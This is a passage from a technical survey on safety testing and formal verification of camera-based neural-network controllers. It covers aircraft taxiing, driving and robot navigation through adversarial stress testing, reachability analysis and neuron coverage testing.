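| Deep Q-learning | 2 | 0.035 | 28 | −197.2 |
| Deep Q-learning | 4 | 0.035 | 39 | −252.9 |
| Deep Q-learning | 6 | 0.035 | 27 | −166.7 |

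The smallest limit that led to a failure was 0.028, or about seven brightness steps out of 255. A constant push to the left was enough to take the aircraft off the taxiway at 0.04 but not at 0.035, where the tree search found that the disturbances first had to turn the aircraft right and then sharply left. With six choices, the aircraft swung back and forth across the centreline until it left the taxiway.

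The tree search could have missed a failure at 0.027, because it started from a single position and covered only part of the possible sequences. With three, four or six choices, it missed the sequence of 21 images that it had found with two. That sequence was still available, since those sets all include 0.035 and −0.035, but each time the search returned a longer and far less likely one.

The likelihoods also need careful interpretation. The table's totals fit a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, under which a disturbance of 0.028 adds −4.84 to the log-likelihood and one of 0.04 adds −8.92. The failure with the largest disturbances is the most likely in the table only because it needs 11 of them instead of 26. More seriously, p(a) doesn't depend on the pattern of the disturbance, so harmless speckle and Marabou's worst case count as equally likely if their largest pixel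 changes are the same.

Julian and colleagues also replaced Marabou with a random search, which generated 5,000 disturbances for each image and used the one that changed the output most. With a limit of 0.035, the aircraft never got more than 5 m from the centreline. The pattern of a disturbance therefore matters as well as its size, and ordinary camera noise of this size would be very unlikely to cause the failures in the table. The random search took about as much computing time as Marabou but found no failures, which shows the benefit of using the network's weights.

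### The gap between the dashes

Julian and colleagues then examined the images from the 21-image failure. The disturbances darkened the lines along the taxiway's edges until they were hard to make out, which suggests that the network relies on them. Around the 14th and 15th seconds, the aircraft crossed the centreline in the gap between two painted dashes, where Marabou could change the output much more than on earlier images. To test whether the gap was responsible, Julian and colleagues applied the learned disturbances from different starting points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge of the taxiway when it crossed the centreline in a gap, but stayed on the taxiway when it crossed on a dash.

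They did not try to find this weak spot from the network alone, but such an analysis would probably have revealed much of it. Marabou can compute the largest output change for any image, so an engineer could have run it on a varied set of taxiway pictures, ranked them by that change, and noticed that those taken between dashes came out worst. However, the set would have needed pictures from an aircraft crossing the centreline at an angle, and a recording of careful taxiing contains few of those.

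The ranking would not have shown that the larger changes take the aircraft off the taxiway. Whether the aircraft leaves the taxiway depends on how far it turns in one second, how well it recovers on the next image and where it is when the next gap comes. The limit of 0.028 and the turn to the right are also properties of the whole loop. On any single image, steering the aircraft right seems to be the opposite of what would make it fail on the left. The outcome also depends on where the aircraft crosses the centreline, so a different starting point might have produced a failure below 0.028.

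### Shadows and a crossing runway

Marabou's disturbances are worst cases that won't necessarily occur naturally. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched instead for ordinary conditions that cause failures. They tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system with the same task and simulator but a different, much larger network.

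| | Julian and colleagues | Fremont and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network input | 8 × 16 pixels, greyscale | 360 × 200 pixels, colour |
| Network size | 3 hidden layers, 32 ReLUs | 24 layers, 5 of them convolutional |
| What the search varied | Pixel values | Weather, time of day, starting position |
| Limit on distance from centreline | 10 m | 1.5 m |
| Start of undisturbed runs | Up to 5 m and 20° off | Up to 8 m and 30° off |
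| Time of day | 9 am to 3 pm | 6 am to 6 pm |

Their toolkit, VerifAI, picks a set of conditions, runs the simulation and computes a score that is positive if the system met its requirement and negative if it didn't. It can use the scores to choose the next conditions. A companion language, Scenic, lets an engineer describe which scenes are possible and how probable each one is. For TaxiNet, a scene had six parameters: two for the aircraft's starting position and one each for its heading, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day.

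Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline at all times. Because many runs started further away than that, Fremont and colleagues gave the aircraft ten seconds to get within 1.5 m, after which it had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. Random sampling was enough to find failures. In about 4,000 runs with randomly chosen conditions, TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2%, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway.

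To find the causes, they plotted the scores against each parameter. TaxiNet consistently performed badly in the early morning, which they attributed to dim light. The aircraft also veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway. The airport map shows another runway crossing at about 1,450 m, and the markings disappear there in the simulator images.

A third pattern was harder to explain. On clear days TaxiNet worked very well at noon but poorly between 2 and 3 pm, when the picture was still bright. Fremont and colleagues compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they repeated the clear-sky runs with shadows switched off in X-Plane, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. A simulator makes this kind of experiment easy because it can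 remove one cause and leave everything else unchanged.

They used a similar substitution to determine which component caused the failures. When they replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading, every run that had failed met the requirement. The control law therefore works with correct estimates, and the failures came from the network's errors. This also suggests that tests on labelled images could have exposed the shadow problem without simulated taxiing, if the images had included clear afternoons.

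Retraining removed many of the failures. Each new version used as many training images as the original.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the Scenic description | 82% | 3.9% |
| Scenes spread evenly over the same range | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes from the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

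Retraining on more varied images removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but not the difficulty at the crossing. Even the version trained with extra images of the crossing usually strayed several metres from the centreline there, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues also tried adding images to the existing random training set. Enlarging it by 20% with more random scenes raised the success rate from 82% to 85%, but adding only images of the crossing, where the network was known to fail, lowered it to 73%. They call a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, but note that TaxiNet is a prototype that Boeing does not intend to deploy.

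These results don't show that the small network is safer than TaxiNet. Julian and colleagues tested under milder conditions and left out the early morning, when TaxiNet did worst. Fremont and colleagues did not search for pixel disturbances. Lighting has remained a concern in later work on TaxiNet. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides Boeing's test images into bright and dark ones and builds a separate statistical model of the network's errors for each group. It then uses these models in a closed-loop analysis to estimate the probability that the aircraft strays too far.

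### Proofs about the estimate

In *Case Study*, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues examined both Boeing's network and the small one without a simulator in the loop. They used Prophecy, a tool that looks for combinations of active and inactive neurons associated with correct or incorrect outputs. In Boeing's network, 1,792 of 13,885 images shared a pattern of five inactive neurons and had a distance estimate within 1 m of the truth. For images with this pattern, the pixels that most affected the five neurons lay between the aircraft's nose and the centreline, where an expert would also look. For one group of images with large errors, the important pixels lay along a blue line on the ground, which probably interfered with the estimate.

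Marabou could not handle the type of neuron in Boeing's network, so Kadron and colleagues attempted proofs only for the small network. They took stretches of consecutive images with the same neuron pattern and recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel within each stretch. They then used Marabou to try to prove that the estimated distance stays within 10 m for every image with that pattern whose pixels fall within those ranges. The proof succeeded for 33 of 111 stretches, the longest of which had 17 images. In a separate experiment, Marabou found counterexamples for 19 of 58 stretches.

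However, the property concerns the network's estimate, not the aircraft's true position. It holds for an aircraft 12 m from the centreline if the network's estimate is 2 m. Boeing's network can't violate it, because its code keeps the estimate within the 10 m limit, yet the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of the runs by Fremont and colleagues. Kadron and colleagues would have preferred to prove that the estimates are correct, but the true position is unknown for most of the images in such a range. They also acknowledge that, using only the network, it is difficult to generate a counterexample that could plausibly occur during taxiing.

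### Later stress tests on cars and trucks

In *How Do We Fail?* (2022), Delecki, Itkina and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to a perception system for cars that detects other vehicles, tracks them and predicts their movement from laser scans. In one test, the disturbances could delete laser points from a single vehicle. The search found that deleting 15 points at one time step turned the vehicle's estimated heading by almost 180 degrees, so the system predicted that the vehicle would drive the opposite way. For comparison, they used an attack that uses the detector's internal features to identify the most important points. This attack deleted 112 points, some at every time step, and the system never detected the vehicle.

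They then added simulated rain to 123 recorded scenes. The feature-based attack caused detection or tracking failures in 69% of scenes, compared with 51% for stress testing with heavy rain, but it deleted a much larger share of the points on each vehicle. It caused no prediction failures, whereas stress testing with lighter rain caused them in 29% of scenes. A prediction failure requires the system to keep tracking a vehicle over several scans while misjudging its course. An attack that treats each scan separately tends to make the system lose the vehicle first. In one case, rain made a car that was going straight ahead appear to be turning into the test vehicle's lane. Delecki and colleagues suggest this could cause unnecessary hard braking, but that can't be tested with a recorded scene.

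*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) returns to closed-loop simulation, using the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the search adds noise to that vehicle's perceived position. The reward has the same form as in the taxiing study. Random noise caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, while adaptive stress testing caused one in 94.6% of 300 runs. However, the collisions were all similar and required very unlikely noise. A slower method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise sequences found so far, produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and far more likely. In five of the nine, the truck could still have avoided the collision by braking.

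The noise model in that study is an assumed upper limit on sensor error, not a measured one. At 50 m, for example, it gives the distance to the other vehicle a standard deviation of 2 m. The search also changes the position estimate directly, so it can't show which camera images or laser scans would cause that error. In the taxiing study, by contrast, Marabou computed the pixel changes that caused each wrong steering command.

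## Computing the unsafe starting positions of camera-guided vehicles

The stress tests on the taxiing network looked for individual runs that ended off the taxiway, but did not map the positions from which the aircraft would leave it. Bak and Tran's backward search comes closer to such a map for ACAS Xu, whose networks take positions and speeds as inputs. The network in a camera-guided vehicle takes an image instead, and there is no formula for the images that a given position can produce.

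Some researchers avoid this problem by training a second network to generate the images. Others render one image at each point of a grid of vehicle states. Both approaches combine the controller with a model of the vehicle's motion, and neither has to search over full simulated runs.

### A network in place of the camera

Sydney Katz (not Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex), Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied the small taxiing network that takes images of 8 by 16 pixels. They replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator that produces images is trained against a discriminator that distinguishes them from real ones. Both also receive the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, so the generator learns to produce the image the camera would take at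 that distance and heading. Images taken at the same distance and heading can still differ, for example in whether a painted dash or a gap is in view, so the generator also takes two random numbers that represent this variation.

1. Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 images from X-Plane, with the aircraft up to 11 m from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. All the images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway.
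2. They trained a convolutional generator on these images. Most verification tools can't handle such a network, so they trained a simpler one, with four layers of 256 ReLUs, to copy its output.
3. They attached the simpler generator to the controller. The joined network has four inputs (distance, heading and the two random numbers) instead of 128 pixels.
4. They divided the distances and headings into 128 × 128 cells, each about 17 cm wide and half a degree high. For each cell, a verification tool computed the smallest and largest steering angle that the joined network can produce anywhere in the cell, with any random numbers between −0.8 and 0.8.
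5. From these angles and the equations of motion, they worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next.

The result is a map of 16,384 cells with arrows from each cell to its possible successors, and the remaining analysis needs no images. Katz and colleagues first checked the property that the aircraft never gets 10 m from the centreline. They marked every cell beyond that limit, then every cell with an arrow to a marked cell, and repeated the second step until they found no new cells. The unmarked cells are safe, and they included every position on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. The undecided cells were near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn.

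The second property is that the controller guides the aircraft towards the centre. To check this, Katz and colleagues followed the arrows forwards from all the cells on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees. The set of reachable cells shrank until, after 16 seconds, it stopped changing and covered only a small area around the centre. So the aircraft reaches this area within 16 seconds and stays there, as long as the generator can make every image the aircraft receives.

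### Images that the generator cannot make

That condition is the main weakness of the method. To measure how much it leaves out, Katz and colleagues used the verification tool to find, for each training image, the closest image that the generator can make for the same position. They measured closeness by Euclidean distance, where changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. The generator's "recall" is the share of training images whose closest generated image is within a chosen distance.

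This measure exposed the flaw in a simple generator that Katz and colleagues had trained directly against the discriminator. That generator produced only images of the gaps between the dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered an aircraft passing a dash. The generator they used instead came much closer to the training images, and its worst match differed mainly by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line.

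A close match doesn't extend the proof to the real image. In the stress tests by Julian and colleagues, disturbances of at most 0.028 per pixel took the aircraft off the taxiway. Even if all 128 pixels change by that much, the distance is only about 0.32. An image can therefore be well within a distance of 1 of the nearest generated image and still lead to a different steering command. The measure also depends on the training images, so it can't detect conditions that are missing from them. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

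### How small overestimates add up

An undecided cell isn't necessarily dangerous, because the method overestimates where the aircraft can go. In the lane example with a perfect network, a car that starts between 0 and 1 m right of centre halves its offset, so it ends up between 0 and 0.5 m. An analysis that keeps only the ranges of the offset (0 to 1 m) and the correction (0 to 0.5 m) must allow for a car that starts at 0 and receives the largest correction, and for one that starts at 1 m and receives none. The resulting range is −0.5 to 1 m, three times as wide as the true one. Rounding up to whole cells widens the range further at every step.

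Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduced the first error by analysing the generator, the controller and the motion together, which preserves the connection between position and steering. To reduce the rounding, they joined several control steps into one large network and rounded only at the end. When they reran the method of Katz and colleagues on the taxiing aircraft, the final set had 661 cells. Their own method gave 383 cells with one step at a time and 240 with two, but the analysis took about 51 machine-hours with one step and 3,955 with two.

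They also analysed a car that brakes behind a stopped vehicle, using 32-by-32-pixel images and a convolutional controller. They divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. As a check, they ran 5,000 simulations from each cell. A cell counts as undecided if no simulation ended in a collision but the analysis could not prove the cell safe.

| Control rate | Cells with a simulated collision | Proved safe, 1 step | Proved safe, 2 steps | Proved safe, 3 steps | Undecided after 3 steps |
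|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per second | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 per second | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 per second | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

At 20 commands per second, the one-step analysis could not prove any cell safe, not even with the car almost stationary and 60 m away. A car in the slowest row of cells moves at most 1.5 cm in a twentieth of a second. But if it starts at the near edge of its cell, it enters the next cell, which is 60 cm long. The analysis then includes every position in that cell, including the near edge, so the car can enter another cell at the next step. In the analysis, an almost stationary car can therefore cover 60 m in about five seconds.

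Slower control means fewer roundings, so the analysis proved many more cells safe even though the car braked slightly worse. An engineer who chose the control rate by the number of proved cells would pick the worst of the three rates.

### Other models of the camera

The random inputs also cause some of the overestimation, because the analysis has to consider every value they can take. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), Geng, Li and colleagues removed these random inputs, so their generator makes exactly one image for each state. During training, they gave more weight to the pixels that most affect the controller and penalised generated images that led to a different command from the real image. On four systems, including a car braking behind a stopped vehicle in the driving simulator CARLA, their bounds on the safety margin were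 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a generator that has random inputs.

They also analysed four-dimensional sets of starting states. On CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, splitting each undecided cell along every dimension left 21.9% of the set undecided after 800 seconds. Their method, which splits a cell along the dimension that most changes the controller's commands, left 8.2% undecided.

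Part of this gain comes from using a generator with only one image per state, which can't represent a cloud, a different car or any other change that the state doesn't include. In the braking system, this generator's runs also deviated from the real ones by 4.45% of the state range, only slightly less than the 5.26% with random inputs. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) keeps extra generator inputs for factors such as lighting and weather, and checks whether the vehicle reaches its goal safely under all of them.

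*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) divides the picture into objects, such as the two arms of a double pendulum, and describes how each one shifts or rotates as the state changes. From this it computes guaranteed upper and lower limits for each pixel. It avoids learned generators because nobody can be sure that they cover every true image. The method suits simple scenes, where geometry determines the whole picture. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes similar limits for scenes made of up to 750,000 small blurred blobs, a common way to build a three-dimensional model from photographs. These limits hold for a whole range of camera positions, but only for the model of the scene, which may differ from the real place.

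### One rendered image per state

Chakraborty and Bansal used the simulator's own images instead. They built a grid with 101 values each for the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its position along a 150-metre stretch of runway and its heading. At each of the 1.03 million grid points, they rendered an image in X-Plane and computed the turn rate from the network's estimates. The rest of the analysis uses these turn rates and doesn't need the simulator or the network.

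The method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, gives each state a margin l, the distance to the nearest failure. For the aircraft this is

l = 10 − |distance from the centreline|

in metres, which is zero or negative once the aircraft has left the runway. The value V of a state is the smallest margin that the vehicle reaches at any time in a run from that state, up to a time limit. If V is zero or negative, the run ends in failure, so these states form the backward reachable set.

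Nobody has to simulate the runs to find V. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) gives the rule for a vehicle that moves in separate steps and can choose its best action. With a fixed controller there is no choice, and the rule becomes

new V(state) = the smaller of l(state) and old V(next state)

For continuous motion the rule turns into a partial differential equation, which Chakraborty and Bansal solved with existing software.

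Network B from the lane example illustrates the rule. The car leaves its lane when its offset exceeds 1.5 m, so l = 1.5 − |offset|. Each step multiplies the offset by 1.1. The grid has a point every 0.25 m and extends beyond the edge of the lane.

1. At the start, V equals l. It is 0.5 at an offset of 1 m, 0.25 at 1.25 m, 0 at 1.5 m and −0.25 at 1.75 m.
2. From 1.25 m the car moves to 1.375 m, halfway between two grid points. V there is the average of 0.25 and 0, so the new value at 1.25 m is 0.125. From 1.5 m the car moves to 1.65 m, where V is −0.15.
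3. In the second update, the car again moves from 1.25 m to 1.375 m, but V there is now the average of 0.125 and −0.15, or about −0.013. A car that starts at 1.25 m therefore leaves its lane within two steps. Multiplying 1.25 by 1.1 twice confirms this, since it gives 1.5125 m.

| Starting offset (m) | V at the start | After 1 update | After 2 updates | After 3 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.169 |
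| 1.25 | 0.250 | 0.125 | −0.013 | −0.164 |
| 1.50 | 0.000 | −0.150 | −0.315 | −0.497 |

Each update extends the analysis by one step for every grid point at once. All the updates use the same stored commands, whereas a simulation has to render new images throughout every run.

The result is an approximation rather than a proof. The aircraft's grid points are 22 cm, 1.5 m and about half a degree apart, so the analysis would miss a feature that causes network errors only between them. Each analysis also covers only one time of day and one kind of weather.

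### From unsafe states to causes

To separate the network's failures from unavoidable ones, Chakraborty and Bansal repeated the computation with perfect estimates of position and heading. Some states near the runway's edge remained unsafe because the aircraft could not turn in time. The network's errors caused all the other unsafe states in the original computation.

They then grouped the failures by hand. They looked for unusual shapes in the unsafe set, simulated a run from a state inside each one and examined the images from that run. When they suspected a cause, they tested it by changing the image.

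- When the aircraft was near the edge and pointing outwards, the camera saw little of the runway and the network's errors were large.
- The unsafe set was larger on the right of the centreline. The camera is on the right wing, so it sees less of the runway from that side.
- The unsafe set was unusually large 110 m along the runway, where the network mistook a side marking for the centreline. After Chakraborty and Bansal had covered the marking with a patch in the colour of the runway, the aircraft stayed on.
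- At night the same starting state was safe, because the marking was too dark to see. When they brightened only the marking in a night image, the network's error grew.
- At 190 m, some states on the left were safe in the morning and unsafe at night, when the centreline was hard to see.

The marking shows why it helps to include the position along the runway. In the generator approach, two random numbers have to represent everything that changes with that position. The training images of Katz and colleagues also came from a stretch that begins about 300 m down the same runway, so their proof doesn't cover the marking.

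The second system was a wheeled robot that navigates scanned office buildings. A network proposes the next point to drive to, and a conventional planner computes the path. The robot's five-dimensional state consists of its two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate. Chakraborty and Bansal computed the states from which the robot reaches its goal without a collision and treated the rest as unsafe.

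The robot clipped table corners and chair legs when it started close to them, and it tried to drive through gaps that were too narrow. It also drove into one wall. When Chakraborty and Bansal recoloured this wall to match another, the network proposed a sensible point on the floor, so the colour was at least part of the cause. Elsewhere, the robot ran into a glass door that showed the floor behind it.

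The aircraft analysis took about 6.5 hours, while simulating from every grid point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days at about 6 seconds per run. But an engineer who only wants to find failures wouldn't simulate every grid point. Random simulation hit the failure at the side marking once in every 145 runs on average, which is about 15 minutes of computing. The 6.5-hour analysis also gives the extent of each failure region and a direct comparison between day and night. It makes a strange result easier to notice too, because someone looking at 145 separate runs might not recognise that one of them has an unusual cause.

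### Detectors trained on the unsafe set

The backward reachable set also provides a way to label images as safe or unsafe. An image taken from a position inside the set precedes a failure, even if the network's estimate for that image is accurate. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, computed 12 such sets for the taxiing aircraft, covering three runways, morning and night, and clear and overcast skies. They used the sets to label 240,000 images and trained a classifier to recognise the unsafe ones.

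They tested the detector at 5 pm, a time absent from the training data, on the same three runways and two new ones. It flagged 90% to 97% of the unsafe images, depending on the runway and the clouds. Many of the flagged images contained runway markings, a cause of failure that Chakraborty and Bansal had identified by hand. The detector missed failures caused by yellow lines, which none of the training runways had. It also made mistakes at the border of the unsafe set, where two almost identical images can have different labels.

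Labelling states by the network's error would have been simpler but inaccurate, because the aircraft recovered from some states with large errors and left the runway from others with small ones. Gupta and colleagues found this problem at every error threshold they tried, and it also occurs for networks A and B in the lane example. Labelling by disagreement among five versions of the network failed too, because all five made the same mistake in some unsafe states.

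Gupta and colleagues then let the detector slow the aircraft by 0.01 m/s for each flagged image, which reduced the share of unsafe states from 25.75% to 18.24%. Slowing the aircraft may have only delayed some failures, though. The system processes 25 images per second, so stopping from 5 m/s takes 20 seconds, while the unsafe sets cover runs of 8 seconds. An aircraft that leaves the runway after 10 seconds would count as safe.

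Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, added a statistical guarantee. They set aside labelled images that the detector had not seen in training and lowered its threshold until it flagged 99.5% of the unsafe ones. The detector should then flag, on average, at least 99.5% of unsafe images in new data from the same conditions. The tests again used a new time of day and two new runways, so the guarantee did not strictly apply, but the detector still flagged 99.2% of unsafe images on average. The lower threshold also caused more false alarms. On the San Francisco runway, which was absent from the training data, accuracy fell from above 80% to about 70%.

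They also retrained the taxiing network on images from its own unsafe set, which reduced the set's volume by 20%. On another runway, the retrained network had a 10% smaller average error but failed from some states where the original had succeeded. They had to balance the new images carefully against the original training data to keep the network from forgetting what it had learned.

### The cost of more dimensions

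The number of points in a grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The robot's grid has about 24 million points, with 51 values for each of the two position coordinates and 21 for each of the other three quantities. Rendering the images and running the network took six days. Adding another quantity with 21 values, such as the brightness of the lights, would raise this to 126 days.

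Chakraborty and colleagues therefore replaced the grid with DeepReach, a method that trains a neural network to approximate V. The network takes time of day and cloud cover as extra inputs, so a single network covers all the conditions for one runway. They still had to render about a million images, which took most of the 15 hours. A grid would have taken about 19 hours, so DeepReach saved little time, although they expect it to save more with more dimensions.

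A learned V can also classify unsafe states as safe. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) tests such methods on a simulated quadrotor that flies among spheres and uses its state instead of camera images. The state has ten dimensions, which is too many for a grid. DeepReach classified almost all the safe states correctly, but it also labelled some states safe from which the quadrotor crashed. Depending on the setting, 0.1% to 13.2% of its runs ended in a collision. The paper's own method is more cautious and reduced this to between 0.004% and 0.16%, but it recognised only 79% of the safe states among dense obstacles.

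*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses neither the grid nor the renderer. It uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how each action changes them. The reachability analysis runs on these numbers. In one experiment the list has 544 numbers, so the value function cannot be computed exactly and must also be learned.

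This makes the world model the weak point. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out that a world model can predict false futures in situations missing from its training data, which often include failures. Compression can also discard the detail that separates a safe state from an unsafe one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) therefore warns that a guarantee for the compressed version does not automatically hold for the real system.

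Other road users are harder still to include, because describing one other car takes at least four more quantities: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. With 21 values for each, the robot's rendering would take about 3,200 years instead of six days. The analysis also needs a rule for how the other driver reacts. Hamilton-Jacobi methods can assume the worst possible reaction at every moment, but in dense traffic almost any state is unsafe if the neighbouring driver is trying to cause a crash. Both braking studies, by Cai and colleagues and Geng and colleagues, avoid the problem because the car ahead has already stopped.

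## Neuron coverage tests on steering networks

Neuron coverage testing takes much less computation than reachability analysis and needs only the network and a set of road images. Software engineers borrowed the idea from code coverage, which is the share of a program's lines that run in at least one test. A line that no test has run may contain an undetected bug.

Code coverage is of no use for testing a neural network, because every image goes through the same lines of code and the learned behaviour is in the weights. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reached 100% code coverage on three steering networks with ten random road images, and proposed counting the neurons that the test images activate instead.

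### Counting active neurons

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The invented network below has four neurons and takes two numbers between 0 and 1, the brightness of the left lane marking (a) and of the right lane marking (b).

| Neuron | Output | Image 1 (a = 0.9, b = 0.2) | Image 2 (a = 0.8, b = 0.9) | Image 3 (a = 1.0, b = 0.3) |
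|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | max(0, a − b) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | max(0, b − a) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | max(0, 1 − a − b) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, image 1 activates neuron 1 and image 2 activates neuron 3. Image 3 activates only neuron 1 again, so the three tests cover two of the four neurons, or 50%. The other two can guide the next tests. Activating neuron 2 takes a road whose right marking is much brighter than its left one, and activating neuron 4 takes a road where both are faint. Few neurons in a real network have such a clear meaning, but testers hope that neurons that no test has activated may still point to unexamined behaviour.

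The coverage figure depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.05, the same three images also cover neuron 2, and coverage rises to 75%. On the three steering networks, with a threshold of 0.75, the ten road images covered only 2.5% to 3.9% of the neurons. Pei and colleagues took the contrast with code coverage as evidence that neuron coverage is the better measure. The contrast shows that ten images leave most neurons uncovered, but not that activating those neurons would reveal any faults.

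### Networks that disagree

New test images have no recorded correct steering angle, so DeepXplore, the tool by Pei and colleagues, compares several networks trained for the same task. If one turns left where the others turn right, at least one is probably wrong.

1. DeepXplore takes a road image on which all the networks agree and picks one network at random to become the dissenter.
2. It picks a neuron that no test has activated yet.
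3. It computes a score that rises when the other networks keep their original answer, when the dissenter abandons it, and when the chosen neuron's output grows.
4. It computes the gradient of this score with respect to the pixels and alters the image slightly in the direction that raises the score. A constraint keeps the change plausible. For example, it may only brighten or darken the whole image evenly, or add small black rectangles that imitate dirt on the lens.
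5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the networks disagree, then saves the image and records which neurons it activated.

For networks that sort images into classes, where c is the class on which they first agreed, the score is

(sum of the other networks' confidence in c) − λ₁ × (the dissenter's confidence in c) + λ₂ × (output of the chosen neuron)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much weight the dissent and the new neuron receive.

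The three steering networks were variants of DAVE-2, a design by the chip maker Nvidia that turns a camera image into a steering angle. Pei and colleagues trained them on about 100,000 images from a public competition run by the education company Udacity, each labelled with the human driver's steering angle. Starting from 2,000 images per network and changing only the lighting, DeepXplore found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 images that made the networks disagree. Finding the first such image took about half a second on a laptop.

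Pei and colleagues counted each of these disagreements as an erroneous behaviour. In one example, a network steers left along the road in the original picture but right, towards the guardrail, in a slightly darker version. They describe this as a crash, although no car moved in the test. The method also misses any mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues considered this unlikely for networks built by different developers, but it happened with the five taxiing networks that Gupta and colleagues compared.

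It is less clear how much the coverage term contributed. Pei and colleagues switched it on and off in three experiments with networks that read handwritten digits. With the term on, coverage rose by little more than one percentage point and the number of disagreements fell by 10% to 14%, while the diversity of the images rose by 7% to 30%. But they measured diversity as the total pixel difference between each new image and its starting image, so a more heavily distorted image scores as more diverse even if it exposes the same fault.

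### Rain, fog and the angle that should not change

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) needs only one network at a time. It uses metamorphic testing, which checks whether outputs relate to each other as they should when nobody knows the correct output for each input. *DeepRoad* (2018), which also applies this idea to steering, illustrates it with a program that computes sines. A tester who doesn't know the sine of x can still check that the program returns opposite values for x and −x. Similarly, a tester can check that the steering angle barely changes when rain starts to fall.

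Tian and colleagues altered road images in nine ways: brightness, contrast, blur, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, and artificial rain and fog. They also wrote a search that combines alterations and keeps an image only if it activates new neurons. In the image-processing part of a network named Chauffeur, 100 original images covered 46% of the neurons. Adding 7,000 images with single alterations raised this to 75%, while the search reached 88% with 254 images.

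Requiring exactly the same angle would have flagged harmless differences, so they allowed an error in proportion to the network's usual one:

(human driver's angle − network's angle on the altered image)² ≤ λ × (mean squared error on the original images)

They set λ to 5. Chauffeur's mean squared error was 0.06, and the networks express angles on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees. If the error uses that scale too, the rule allows a deviation of up to √(5 × 0.06) ≈ 0.55, or nearly 14 degrees.

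Some alterations change the correct steering angle. A picture shifted sideways looks as if the car has drifted in its lane, and a good network should steer back. Tian and colleagues therefore counted single alterations only if they left the network's average error close to its original value. They did not apply this filter to rain, fog or the stacked alterations.

The test reported 6,339 erroneous behaviours across three of the top networks from the Udacity competition, each an altered image for which a network's output broke the rule.

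| Alteration | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single (blur, brightness, shift and others) | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Stacked, guided by coverage | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 |

Almost two thirds of the total, 4,112 errors, comes from one network, Rambo, in fog. That is useful to know about Rambo, but these errors probably reflect a single weakness. The count also depends on λ. With λ at 1 instead of 5, single alterations produce 23,391 errors, and with λ at 10 they produce three. The fog count varies less, from 9,018 with λ at 1 to 2,801 with λ at 10.

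Tian and colleagues checked the reported errors by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms because the steering was still safe. They also retrained Epoch on images with added rain and fog. Its error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on new foggy images and from 0.13 to 0.07 on rainy ones.

The search guided by coverage produced only 820 of the errors, though it had kept just 1,339 images in the coverage experiment. Coverage guidance may not explain this apparently high success rate, because stacked alterations distort an image more than single ones, and a random stack of the same depth might have caused as many errors.

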